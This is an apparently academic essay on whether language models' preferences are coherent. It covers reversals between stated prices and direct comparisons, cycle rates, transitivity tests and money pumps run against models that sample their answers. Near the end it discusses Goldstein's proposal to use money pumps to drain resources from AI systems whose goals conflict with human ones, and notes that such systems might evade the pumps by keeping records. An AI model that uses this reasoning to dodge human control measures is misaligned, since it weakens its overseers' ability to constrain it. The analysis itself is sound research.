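A more demanding test is whether a model's prices agree with its comparisons. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran one in July 2026 on six models. They gave each model a short description of a user, such as someone who mainly wants a cheap flight, and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms:

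- An item query asks for the most the user would pay for one item.
- An offer-pair query names two items with their listed prices and asks how far the second price would have to rise or fall to make the user indifferent.

If a model's answers come from a single set of dollar values, its answers to one kind of question should predict its answers to the other. Suppose a model values hotel room X at $200 and room Y at $260, and the listed prices are $150 and $190. The user would gain $50 from X and $70 from Y, so when the model compares the two offers directly, it should answer that Y could cost $20 more and still be as good as X. If it answers that Y must become $15 cheaper to match X, its values for the individual rooms favour Y, but its direct comparison favours X. Ford and colleagues call this a reversal, and count it only when the difference is too large to attribute to sampling noise.

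They also checked the comparisons against each other. If Y is better than X by $20 and Z is better than Y by $10, then Z should be better than X by $30.

Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. The table shows how often the average answers disagreed by more than sampling noise would explain, based on a 95% confidence interval for each test.

| Model | Direct comparison against a chain of comparisons (96 tests) | Comparison against item prices (48 tests) | Reversals between comparison and item prices |
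|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 20 | 1 |

Ford and colleagues then looked for the dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers, allowing each item any value. They did this separately for nine combinations of product and user. Five models failed the consistency test on all nine, and Qwen failed it on four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 19% and 45% for hotels.

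Qwen had the largest average error of the six models on hotels, $247. Real disagreements are harder to detect when a model's answers vary a lot from call to call, so Qwen's short list of failures probably doesn't mean it was the most consistent.

In a side experiment, Ford and colleagues divided a change, such as a longer flight, into smaller steps and compared the sum of a model's answers with its direct answer for the whole change. GPT-OSS's total differed from its direct answer by an average of 8% of the price with 2 steps and 36% with 16. The gap grew with more steps for all six models, but the experiment covered only four such paths, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction.

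Some of the disagreement could come from the test's assumption that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which ignores budgets. A user with only $300 to spend on a hotel might name $300 as their maximum for two rooms even though they like one much better, and a direct comparison would reveal that preference. The models were also estimating what someone else would pay from a sentence or two of description. Their inconsistency may therefore be a failure to estimate the user's preferences consistently, and is little evidence about any preferences of their own. Ford and colleagues didn't put the same questions to human subjects, so it isn't known whether people would be more consistent.

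### Losing $2 on a reversal

Economists have long known that people sometimes put a higher price on one option and then choose the other. A dealer could exploit a model that prices A at $9 and B at $7 but picks B when offered a choice between the two.

| Trade | Why the model agrees | Cash left |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with cash only | | $20 |
| Buys A for $9 | it priced A at $9 | $11 |
| Swaps A for B | it chooses B over A | $11 |
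| Sells B for $7 | it priced B at $7 | $18 |

The model ends with neither item and $2 less than it started with. It values A at $9 and B at $7 but prefers B to A, so its preferences form a cycle that includes money. The model would be indifferent about trading at exactly $9 and $7, so a careful dealer would charge $8.99 for A, pay $7.01 for B and make $1.98.

The stated buying price of B isn't enough to show that the model would make the last trade, because someone who would pay at most $7 for a thing may refuse to sell it for less than $10 once they own it. If the model behaves like this, it keeps B and the pump stops. An experimenter would have to ask for a selling price as well as a buying price, but Ford and colleagues asked only what the user would pay, and they ran no trades. The reversals they found, at most 6 in 48 comparisons for any model, are candidates for a money pump.

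A reversal could cost someone money if they let a model shop for them. A shopping program might use the model's stated prices to decide what to buy and its direct comparisons to decide what to exchange, and the user would lose money when the two were inconsistent.

### Whether preferences affect effort

People show that they want something by working for it. Researchers in 2026 tested whether language models do the same. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure on seven recent models and obtained a coherent ranking from each. They then told each model that it was competing in a contest and that performing well would bring about a particular outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking.

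The tasks were persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, technical incident reports, and Chinese-to-English translations. The researchers chose writing tasks because urging models to try harder had not improved their scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. A panel of three language models judged which of two outputs was better, and the main results included only unanimous verdicts.

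No model wrote reliably better for outcomes it ranked highly on any of the four tasks, and larger differences in fitted utility didn't improve quality. The models could do better, since quality rose on all four tasks when the prompt urged them to make their best effort. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved the essays and grant summaries.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't believe the contest was real. But when the researchers used the same kind of prompt with a harmful outcome, such as funding for bioweapons research, the models' work got worse overall, so they were evidently able to take the outcome into account. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and a model could respond to the mention of bioweapons without believing in the contest. The experiment also relied on language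 models as judges and covered only four kinds of writing.

The researchers concluded that we should assume by default that current models have no desires of the kind that motivate people. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it tested only one way a desire might show itself. The result does weaken the inference from "the model picks A over B" to "the model will give something up to get A", which a money pump relies on whenever the dealer charges a fee. But paying a fee in a prompt takes no extra effort, so a model that works no harder for A than for B might still accept a dealer's offer to swap B for A for $20. An experimenter therefore has to test the trade directly.

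## Testing whether cycles are more than sampling noise

An experimenter has to find a cycle before trying the dean's trades on a language model. Suppose a model, asked once about each pair, picks contract A over B, B over C and C over A. The model may still tend to rank the contracts consistently, because its answers are sampled and one unusual answer out of three can turn a ranking into a cycle.

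### How often chance produces a cycle

Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and follows this ranking with probability 0.9 on each pair. It picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. The opposite cycle requires two departures from the ranking, so its probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. In total, 9% of triples (sets of three options, with one answer per pair) will be cyclic, even though the ranking never changes.

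A model that follows its ranking with probability p on every pair produces cycles at a rate of p(1 − p). The rate is 25% for coin tosses and 24% at p = 0.6, so one answer per pair can barely distinguish a weak ranking from no ranking.

A count of cycles is hard to interpret on its own. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 when the models judged which of two long answers to a question was better. But a judge with a fixed ranking would produce the same rates if it followed that ranking in 95%, 86% and 81% of comparisons, respectively.

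The expected rate of cycles also depends on how the noise works. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a chooser that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time must pick A over C about 99% of the time. It then rarely picks C over A, so the expected rate of cycles falls from 9% to 2%. An experimenter therefore has to choose a noise model before deciding whether there are more cycles than noise would produce.

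Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, used two such baselines for eight models' choices between films. One replaced every choice with a coin toss, and the other gave each film a fixed Bradley-Terry strength. The coin-toss baseline, which *Utility Engineering* also used, is easy to beat, because even a slight but steady leaning produces fewer cycles. The Bradley-Terry baseline tests whether a model has more cycles than a noisy ranking would produce.

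Repeating each question and taking the majority answer reduces the number of cycles caused by sampling noise. If a model follows its ranking 60% of the time, 19% of triples will still look cyclic with 11 calls per pair, and about 2% will with 101 calls per pair.

### Three conditions on choice probabilities

With enough repeats, the experimenter can estimate P(A,B), the probability that the model picks A over B, for each pair of options and test whether these probabilities are consistent with each other.

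Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A,C) is at least 0.5. A chooser satisfies it if a single ranking, possibly with ties, agrees with the majority of its answers on every pair. The chooser may depart from the ranking often, as long as it follows the ranking at least half the time on each pair.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter, requiring that P(A,C) be at least as large as both P(A,B) and P(B,C) under the same conditions. This holds for a chooser that gives each option a fixed score, adds independent random noise from the same distribution to each score, and picks the option with the higher total. If A's score is above B's and B's is above C's, the difference between A's and C's scores is at least as large as either of the other differences, so the noise is no more likely to reverse it.

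The triangle inequality sets a limit on how strongly the answers can cycle:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

If a chooser draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and follows it, its probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A add up to at most two. No single ranking can agree with all three of those preferences, so each agrees with at most two, and the average over rankings can't exceed two either. The same limit applies to the cycle in the other direction. With up to five options, if every triple satisfies both limits, some mixture of rankings produces the probabilities. Larger sets need further conditions.

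| P(A,B) | P(B,C) | P(A,C) | Weak | Strong | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.84 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | holds | fails | holds |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | fails | fails | holds |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | fails | fails | fails |

The third and fourth rows are examples from *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). They show that neither weak stochastic transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. A chooser can have a majority ranking even though no mixture of rankings explains its choices, and a mixture of rankings can produce a majority cycle.

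### A cycle built from consistent rankings

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a mixture of this kind to argue that language models are bound to have cyclic preferences. Goldstein imagines a model that spreads its probability over four rankings of three actions.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
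| A, B, C | 0.4 | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | yes | no | yes |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | no | no | yes |
| Total probability of "yes" | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model favours A over B, B over C and C over A, each with probability 0.6. (His text puts the share of rankings with A above B at 0.8, but it works out to 0.6 from his table.) Weak stochastic transitivity fails because P(A,C) is only 0.4. The triangle inequality holds because the three probabilities add up to 1.8. This is Condorcet's voting cycle, with rankings inside one model in place of voters.

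Under greedy selection, this model would give the same three cyclic answers every time. Under sampling, 28% of its single-trial triples would be cyclic, compared with 24% for a model that follows a fixed ranking 60% of the time. The majority cycle is real, but it would be hard to detect by asking each question only once. This comparison does not show whether a dealer could profit from the cycle.

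A model can spread its probability over many rankings without producing a cycle, although Goldstein claims that cycles are guaranteed if it spreads over enough of them. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the majority answers always agree with it, so they cannot form a cycle. Even when no ranking has that much, there may be no cycle. Suppose a model gives probability 0.3 each to the rankings ABC and BAC, and 0.2 each to BCA and CBA, with the best option listed first. The majority answers put B above A, A above C and B above C, which is not a cycle. Whether there is a cycle depends on how the rankings disagree, which the experimenter has to measure.

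Goldstein also objects to calling the variation in a model's answers noise. He argues that human lapses may be random departures from an underlying preference, whereas a language model simply follows its token probabilities. But the three conditions apply to the probabilities wherever they come from. If a model's token probabilities for choices between options satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a single set of scores on those options may describe the probabilities well, even if nothing inside the model corresponds to the scores.

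### How many repeats a test needs

Statisticians usually test weak stochastic transitivity by assuming that it holds and looking for evidence against it. An experimenter who asks each question three times will seldom find enough evidence to reject transitivity, but this doesn't show that the model is transitive. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) therefore assumes that transitivity fails and accepts transitivity only if the data make failure implausible.

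Suppose the majority answers rank A above B above C. The main risk is that A and C are really tied or reversed. If A beat C in a share x of n comparisons, the test calculates

2n [ x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x)) ],

which is zero for an even split and grows as the split becomes more lopsided or the number of comparisons rises. At the usual 5% error rate, the result must exceed about 4.23. The combined figure for the other two pairs must pass the same threshold.

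This takes about 105 comparisons per pair if all three pairs split 60 to 40, and about 420 if they split 55 to 45. With 20 calls per pair, as in *Utility Engineering*, A would have to beat C at least 15 times. Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 comparisons per pair, far more than most experiments on language models.

### An early test on Llama models

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (February 2025). Half were base models, which only continue text, and Meta had trained the other half further to chat or follow instructions.

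The options were gambles from earlier experiments on people. In one set of five, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. Someone might ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, but choose the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last. They would then prefer each gamble to the next and the last to the first, which is a cycle.

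Each language model chose between every pair of gambles in five such sets, in both orders, with ten random seeds and six ways of writing the odds and prizes. This produced 60,000 answers. The researchers then compared two hypotheses, weak stochastic transitivity and that the language model drew from a mixture of rankings, with an unrestricted statistical model that allowed any choice probabilities.

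For each comparison they computed a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They counted values above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, values below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and values in between as inconclusive. A Bayes factor can therefore provide evidence for transitivity, rather than just a failure to find violations.

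Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against a hypothesis. Ten were against the mixture of rankings and one was against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruction-following versions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six came from prompts that wrote the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize.

These results are weaker evidence of transitive preferences than they appear. The researchers combined the answers from both orders, so a model that always chose the first gamble would have split every pair evenly. Even splits comfortably satisfy the triangle inequality, with a sum of 1.5, although such a model has shown no preference. The base models may have done well partly for this reason. The mixture hypothesis was also the best supported in most cases, but Bayes factors favor the more restrictive hypothesis when both fit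 the data. For five options, the mixture hypothesis allows only 5% of the possible choice probabilities, while weak stochastic transitivity allows 12%.

### Seven open models and a measure of shortfall

A study from September 2026 reached a less favourable result on newer models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Four tasks each had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs in each:

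- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, from an online experiment called the Moral Machine
- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Chawla and colleagues measured how far the answers fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. They sorted the items by average win rate and took every triple i, j, k in that order. The shortfall for a triple is

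max( 0, max(P(i,j), P(j,k)) − P(i,k) ).

If i beats j 70% of the time and j beats k 70% of the time, but i beats k only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 10 percentage points. This shortfall was averaged over all the triples.

Sampling noise alone would produce some shortfall, so they estimated how much. They fitted a curve that converts the difference between two items' average win rates into a choice probability. The curve could have any shape, as long as a larger difference never lowered the probability. They used the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with the same number of comparisons as the real data, and calculated the shortfall in each set. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

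A model could also fail because the experimenters mixed answers to different prompts. Chawla and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, with random letters as labels, and with four system prompts. Two of the four prompts gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian judging jokes. The researchers repeated the analysis within each of the eight combinations of prompt and order. The excess shortfall appeared in all eight for each of the 27 combinations of model and task they reported, so neither wording nor order can fully explain it.

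The simulation uses an item's average win rate as a stand-in for its score, an approximation that Chawla and colleagues justify for scores that lie close together. The approximation might account for a very small excess, such as the 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 on city populations. It is a less plausible explanation for OLMo 3's 9.2 points on the Moral Machine.

### What the shortfall rules out

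Chawla and colleagues base their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the answers on the false claim that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Goldstein's four rankings form a random utility model, since each choice follows an ordering drawn at random, yet they violate even weak stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from the narrower assumption that scores are fixed and noise is independent and identically distributed.

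The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* doesn't make that assumption, because it gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0. A's variance is 15.5, and the other two have variances of 0.5. The model predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 84% of the time, and A beats C 69% of the time. The strong condition requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time, so these choices violate it even though the means form a single ranking and the majority answers follow that ranking.

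So the excess shortfall is evidence against the Bradley-Terry model and a Thurstonian model with equal variances. It doesn't rule out every model with one ranking or show that a majority cycle exists. For example, if a model chooses A over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.6, there is no majority cycle for a dealer to exploit.

Some of the triples form majority cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the shortfall reported in the paper's tables combines cycles like this one with triples that have a clear majority ranking.

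### One ordering or several

To explain the shortfalls, Chawla and colleagues propose that a language model has several internally consistent orderings and uses a different one from call to call. In their mixture model, each answer comes from ordering k with probability π_k. That ordering has its own Bradley-Terry scores and its own chance α_k of a coin toss, which allows for models that say they are picking at random. Given ordering k, the probability of choosing i over j is

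α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × B_k(i,j),

where B_k(i,j) is the Bradley-Terry probability from that ordering's scores.

The researchers allowed up to five orderings and estimated their weights from the data. They summarised the weights π_k as an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ π_k ln π_k). Two equally weighted orderings give 2, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

The table gives this number for each model and task. The figure in brackets is the median excess shortfall, in percentage points, over the eight combinations of prompt and order. An asterisk marks fits that did not converge reliably.

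| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 (7.8) | 4.1 (2.1) | 1.6* (2.4) | 3.0 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 (2.6) | 2.0 (1.9) | 2.0 (1.2) | 2.2 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 (8.6) | 1.0 (4.1) | 1.0 (2.8) | 1.0 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 (3.3) | 1.0 (3.1) | 3.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 (9.2) | 1.0 (7.7) | 3.5* (5.8) | 4.9 (6.3) |
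| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* (3.9) | 4.5 (5.5) | 1.9 (3.8) | 3.0 (3.0) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 (8.6) | 3.0* (not given) | 1.0 (1.7) | 1.1 (0.02) |

The fit produced a single ordering in eight of the 28 combinations, yet all eight had an excess shortfall. OLMo 3 on half-lives had one of the largest. Multiple orderings therefore can't fully explain the excess. A model may weigh different features for different pairs, or its noise may be correlated between items. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate correlated noise from multiple orderings. Preferential gaps could also contribute.

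The case for several orderings is strongest where they improve prediction. The researchers tested whether they do by holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases the mixture predicted the held-out pairs at least as well as the versions with one ordering. It improved prediction most on the Moral Machine and half-lives. It improved prediction little or not at all on jokes and populations, even though the fit found about two or more orderings for four of the seven models on each of these tasks.

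On factual questions, several orderings seem to reflect confusion rather than competing values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1's most heavily weighted ordering placed it 41st of the 50 cities, but two others, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third.

The orderings are also hard to identify from pairwise choices. A model that used the ranking A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half would split every pair evenly, as would a model tossing coins. The mixture model can distinguish such cases only through its assumptions about scores and noise. On simulated data it recovered up to four orderings well, but it did worse with five or when coin tosses dominated. The researchers also fitted it to answers pooled over prompts and orders, so one ordering might come from the comedian prompt and another from the prompt without a role. They controlled for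 wording and order in the shortfall test, but not when estimating the number of orderings.

### Reading the probabilities directly

Wasson and colleagues, who include all three researchers behind the Llama study, avoided sampling noise. They asked the models which of two situations was morally worse, with "1" or "2" as the answer, and read the probabilities of those two tokens directly. Between January and April 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning turned off.

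The situations violated seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities, for a total of 60 sets across all models.

| Condition | Sets that satisfied it, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time on every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time on every pair | 8 |
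| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

The researchers describe this structure as weak and unstable. But 36 of the 60 sets had a majority ranking, far more than chance would produce, since only 0.24% of the ways to pick a winner in each of 21 pairs form a ranking of seven options. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with a majority ranking in 10 of its 12 sets and six of the eight sets that met the 90% standard.

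The low figure for mixtures fits poorly with the explanation that Chawla and colleagues propose, since any mixture of Bradley-Terry orderings must satisfy the triangle inequality. However, a model that follows one ranking almost perfectly can still fail the test by a tiny margin. If it picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time, and C over A 3% of the time, the three proportions add up to 2.01, just above the limit of 2. The two studies also used different models and questions.

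Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. With these averages, four of the five models satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture condition, including Gemini, which had failed the mixture condition in all 12 separate sets. Averaging pulls probabilities towards an even split, where the triangle inequality is easier to satisfy. Pooling can therefore hide a cycle, although it can also create one, as it does with Condorcet's voters. Song and colleagues pooled both orders in the Llama experiment, which may have hidden some violations. A dealer makes each offer in one wording and order, so an experimenter looking for a cycle to exploit needs the probabilities for that exact prompt.

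## From a cycle to a loss when answers are sampled

A language model with a majority cycle loses money only when someone trades on the cycle. The dean could predict the recruit's every answer because the recruit's preferences determined it, but a model that favours contract C over A with a probability of 0.6 will still refuse to swap A for C about four times in ten. How much a dealer can collect from the model depends on how it turns its probabilities into answers and on whether its earlier trades are still in its context.

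### Why a word predictor might cycle

Goldstein traces the cycle in his four-ranking example to the way a language model answers questions about choices. In decision theory, an agent estimates how well each action would satisfy its desires and takes the best one. A next-word predictor instead estimates how likely each answer is to follow the prompt and outputs a likely one. Goldstein thinks the second procedure can't replace the first, no matter how much data and computing power go into training.

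Suppose first place in one of his rankings is worth 3 points, second place 2 and third place 1. Averaged over the four rankings by their probabilities, each option scores exactly 2 points. A chooser who averaged this way would be indifferent and would not pay even a cent to swap. The next-word predictor in effect compares the options in each pair by the total probability of the rankings that favor each one, which produces the 60-to-40 cycle.

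The argument assumes that token probabilities are semantically coherent, meaning that they follow from what the text means. A coherent model that answers "Is A true?" with "yes" 40% of the time must answer "Is A not true?" with "no" 40% of the time. For choices, the answers on every pair must come from a single probability distribution over rankings. Goldstein defends the assumption as a requirement of ideal rationality, since reasoning that ignores meaning won't reliably lead from truths to truths. Real models can fall short of it, and he cites one that had learned the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" but couldn't say who the first woman in space was.

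Experiments have given this assumption mixed support. Song and colleagues mostly found answers that fit such a distribution, but Wasson and colleagues rarely did. Where the assumption fails, Goldstein's table is unreliable, because the model's cycles could be stronger than any mixture of rankings allows, or the model could have no cycles.

Goldstein's argument also requires the model to spread its probability widely. He says that developers train models to predict varied human text, which a model with all its probability on one answer would predict badly. He adds that training penalises extreme predictions. But chatbots also go through further training that rewards the answers people prefer. Goldstein mentions this training in a footnote and treats it as irrelevant.

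It matters because his own assumption restricts cycles to fairly even splits. By the triangle inequality, the three probabilities around a cycle can't all exceed two-thirds. In *Utility Engineering*, GPT-4o gave its more frequent answer 90% of the time on average. Such a model could still have cycles among the pairs where its answers are most evenly split, but most of its choices are too lopsided to form a cycle.

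More recent tests also suggest that the number of violations depends on how much a model reasons, not only on its architecture. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work from the same year by Tak and colleagues, who found that models widely violated the axioms of expected utility theory but complied substantially better when they used more tokens for reasoning.

### Two orderings are not always enough

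Goldstein claims that sampling makes a model more vulnerable to money pumps than greedy selection does. In his view, a model that samples is vulnerable if it gives any probability to two different orderings. It could use one ordering to compare A with B and B with C, and the other to compare A with C, which would complete a cycle.

When a model samples each answer from one of two orderings of three options, its choices can form a cycle for only some pairs of orderings. If the orderings, from best to worst, are A, B, C and B, A, C, the model never picks C over anything, and a cycle requires each option to be picked once. If one ordering is A, B, C, a cycle is possible only if the other ranks C above A. Of the 15 possible pairs of orderings, the six that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options never produce a cycle, and the other nine can.

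A model that samples from the orderings A, B, C and B, A, C can still lose money. Suppose it holds A. The dealer offers B for a small fee until the model accepts, then offers A for a small fee until it accepts again. If the orderings are equally likely and the model draws a new one for each answer, it returns to A after four offers on average, having paid two fees. If one ordering has a probability of 0.9, the round trip takes about 11 offers. So Goldstein is right that two orderings can be enough for repeated losses. But the losses come from answering the same question differently on different occasions, and they don't require a cycle among three options.

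### Running the dean's trades

The dean now trades with the model that has four orderings. The model starts with contract A. The dean offers C for A, then B for C, then A for B, repeating any offer the model refuses. Each swap has a fee too small to change the choice probabilities. The figures that follow are illustrative calculations, not measurements of a real model.

Under greedy selection, the model accepts every offer because the probability of accepting each one is 0.6. After three offers, it has paid three fees and returned to its original option, so the cycle can repeat.

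When answers are sampled with a separate call for each offer, the model accepts 60% of the time, so one acceptance takes about 1.67 offers (1/0.6) on average. A full round of three trades therefore takes five offers on average and still costs three fees. Losses build up 40% more slowly than they would if the model accepted every offer.

The result changes if the model draws one ordering at the start of a conversation and keeps to it.

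| Ordering, best to worst | Probability | Swaps it accepts | Fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | none | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | A for C, then C for B | 2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A for C | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | A for C | 1 |

The model pays an average of 0.8 fees per conversation, then refuses every further swap, however often the dean repeats his offer. It never completes a round, because a model whose ordering has no cycle rejects at least one of the swaps. In every row it finishes with the contract it ranks first, so any fees it pays get it a contract it prefers to the one it had. This is true even of a model with the ordering B, C, A, which pays two fees to get from A to B when a direct swap would have cost one.

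All three versions of the model have the same choice probabilities when an experimenter asks about each pair in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. The experimenter therefore can't predict from those probabilities alone how much the dean will collect. To find out, the experimenter has to run the trades in the same format, and with the same selection method, as in the intended use.

### The same fees without a cycle

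The experimenter needs a control before blaming a cycle for the loss. If the dean makes the same offers to a program that tosses a fair coin each time, the program accepts each swap after two offers on average, so it pays three fees in six offers. The cyclic model, when sampled, pays three fees in five. Reporting only that the model went round the circle and lost money is therefore not enough to show that a cycle caused the loss, because the coin-tossing program does the same.

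A chooser with a definite ranking can lose money just as fast as the cyclic model. Suppose it picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. Its majority answers rank A above B above C. The dean needs 1/0.4 offers on average to get it to trade A for C, and 1/0.8 for each of the other two swaps, again five in total. Even a chooser that follows its ranking 90% of the time for every pair eventually completes the cycle, paying three fees in about 12 offers.

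The speed of the pump therefore doesn't reveal a cycle, so the experimenter has to record how often the model accepts each of the three offers. Only the cyclic model accepts each one more than half the time. With rates near 60%, showing this takes about a hundred trials of each offer, as Toyoda's test for transitivity would require.

The experimenter can also offer the model a swap that nobody should want, such as paying $20 to exchange contract A for an identical contract. A program that answers at random accepts half the time, so its other payments are not evidence of how it values the contracts. A model that refuses this swap is at least responding to the fee. It could still be choosing at random between contracts that differ, so the experimenter also needs the acceptance rates.

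### Sure losses and likely losses

Philosophers use money pumps to show a guaranteed loss, not just a loss on average. Rabinowicz describes such arguments generally as decision problems in which someone with the wrong preferences or beliefs acts to their guaranteed disadvantage, against a dealer who knows no more than they do. The recruit's preferences guarantee each swap, and so do the cyclic model's probabilities under greedy selection.

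When answers are sampled independently, no fixed number of offers guarantees that the model completes a round. After five offers, the cyclic model has paid three fees on average, but there is a 32% chance that it has not yet completed a round. After ten offers, the chance is about 1%. With no limit on the number of offers, both the cyclic model and the coin are practically certain to complete a round eventually, because a refusal costs nothing and every acceptance moves them one step further.

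Someone who relies on a model to shop may not care whether a loss is certain or only likely, since a program that pays an average of three needless fees in five offers is bad either way. But the money-pump argument is meant to show that the agent's preferences are at fault, because they make it rational to accept each offer. A sampled answer may go against the model's usual choice, and then the loss comes partly from the model's failure to act on its preferences. Goldstein rejects this description because he sees no underlying preference that sampling could disturb. If he is right, it is less clear that the model has any preferences to criticise.

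### The model and the conversation

Goldstein considers three ways a language model might escape his result. The most promising relies on asking the questions in a single conversation, whereas he asked each one separately. The context would then include the model's earlier choices of A over B and B over C. A capable model could then be certain that the consistent answer is A over C, and nothing in its architecture would prevent it from giving that answer.

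Goldstein therefore distinguishes two candidates for the agent. The "agent of the model" is the underlying network, whose preferences we would have to find by pooling its answers across conversations. The "agent of the context" exists only within one conversation and takes shape from its first answers. One network could produce many such agents, each coherent but with different preferences. He credits a related idea to Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who describe a chatbot as a device that plays different characters in response to different prompts.

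The model that keeps one ordering per conversation is a simple agent of the context, and the dean can't pump it within a conversation, but he can across conversations. Suppose the model carries its contract into each new conversation but draws a new ordering there, and the dean resumes with the next offer in the circle. By the same kind of calculation, he collects about 0.87 fees per conversation in the long run and completes a round about every three and a half conversations. Whoever owns the contract and pays the fees loses money, even though each agent of the context has acted sensibly.

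Giving the model a record of its trades therefore changes what the experiment tests. If the model pays only when it has no record, the result supports Goldstein's distinction. If it also pays when it can see the full record, the excuse that different agents made the trades is much weaker.

Goldstein compares the agent of the context to a resolute chooser. He leaves open whether the early answers give the model new, coherent preferences or merely override incoherent ones. Gustafsson would object only if they override incoherent preferences, but an experimenter who sees only the choices can't easily tell the two cases apart.

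The distinction also limits a safety measure that Goldstein proposes. He suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, and that the pumps might work even on systems that knew about the weakness. He concedes that a system that can see its past answers may avoid the pumps, and infers that short conversations could be safer. The proposal works best on a system that keeps its wealth between conversations but keeps no financial records, and a system able to manage large resources would probably need such records.

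### Coherence inside the network

Goldstein's second possible escape is that a model might have coherent beliefs and desires even though its answers are incoherent. He imagines a person trapped in a language model who can control only its token probabilities. That person could have coherent preferences even if the model accepted losing trades.

Researchers have looked for such hidden states, mostly beliefs, in token probabilities and in the network's internal activations. Goldstein replies that these states don't produce actions the way beliefs do. A belief combines with a desire to make an action attractive, whereas a token probability makes an answer likely. Probability and value also follow different rules. If A and B can't both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities, while its expected value is a weighted average of their values. So we can't simply read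 token probabilities as values.

He accepts that a network might develop a real utility function in its inner layers and use it to control the token probabilities, but thinks the outputs would still be incoherent. But if the utility function controlled the probabilities well enough to make one answer for each pair nearly certain, the answers would follow its ranking.

This is close to Goldstein's third escape, giving up one of the assumptions about token probabilities. A model could put nearly all the probability on one option in every choice, or it could abandon semantic coherence, perhaps by treating some comparisons as primary and deriving the rest from them. For example, if it gave A over B and B over C a probability of 0.6 each, it would give A over C at least 0.51, even though the rankings behind the first two answers imply only 0.4.

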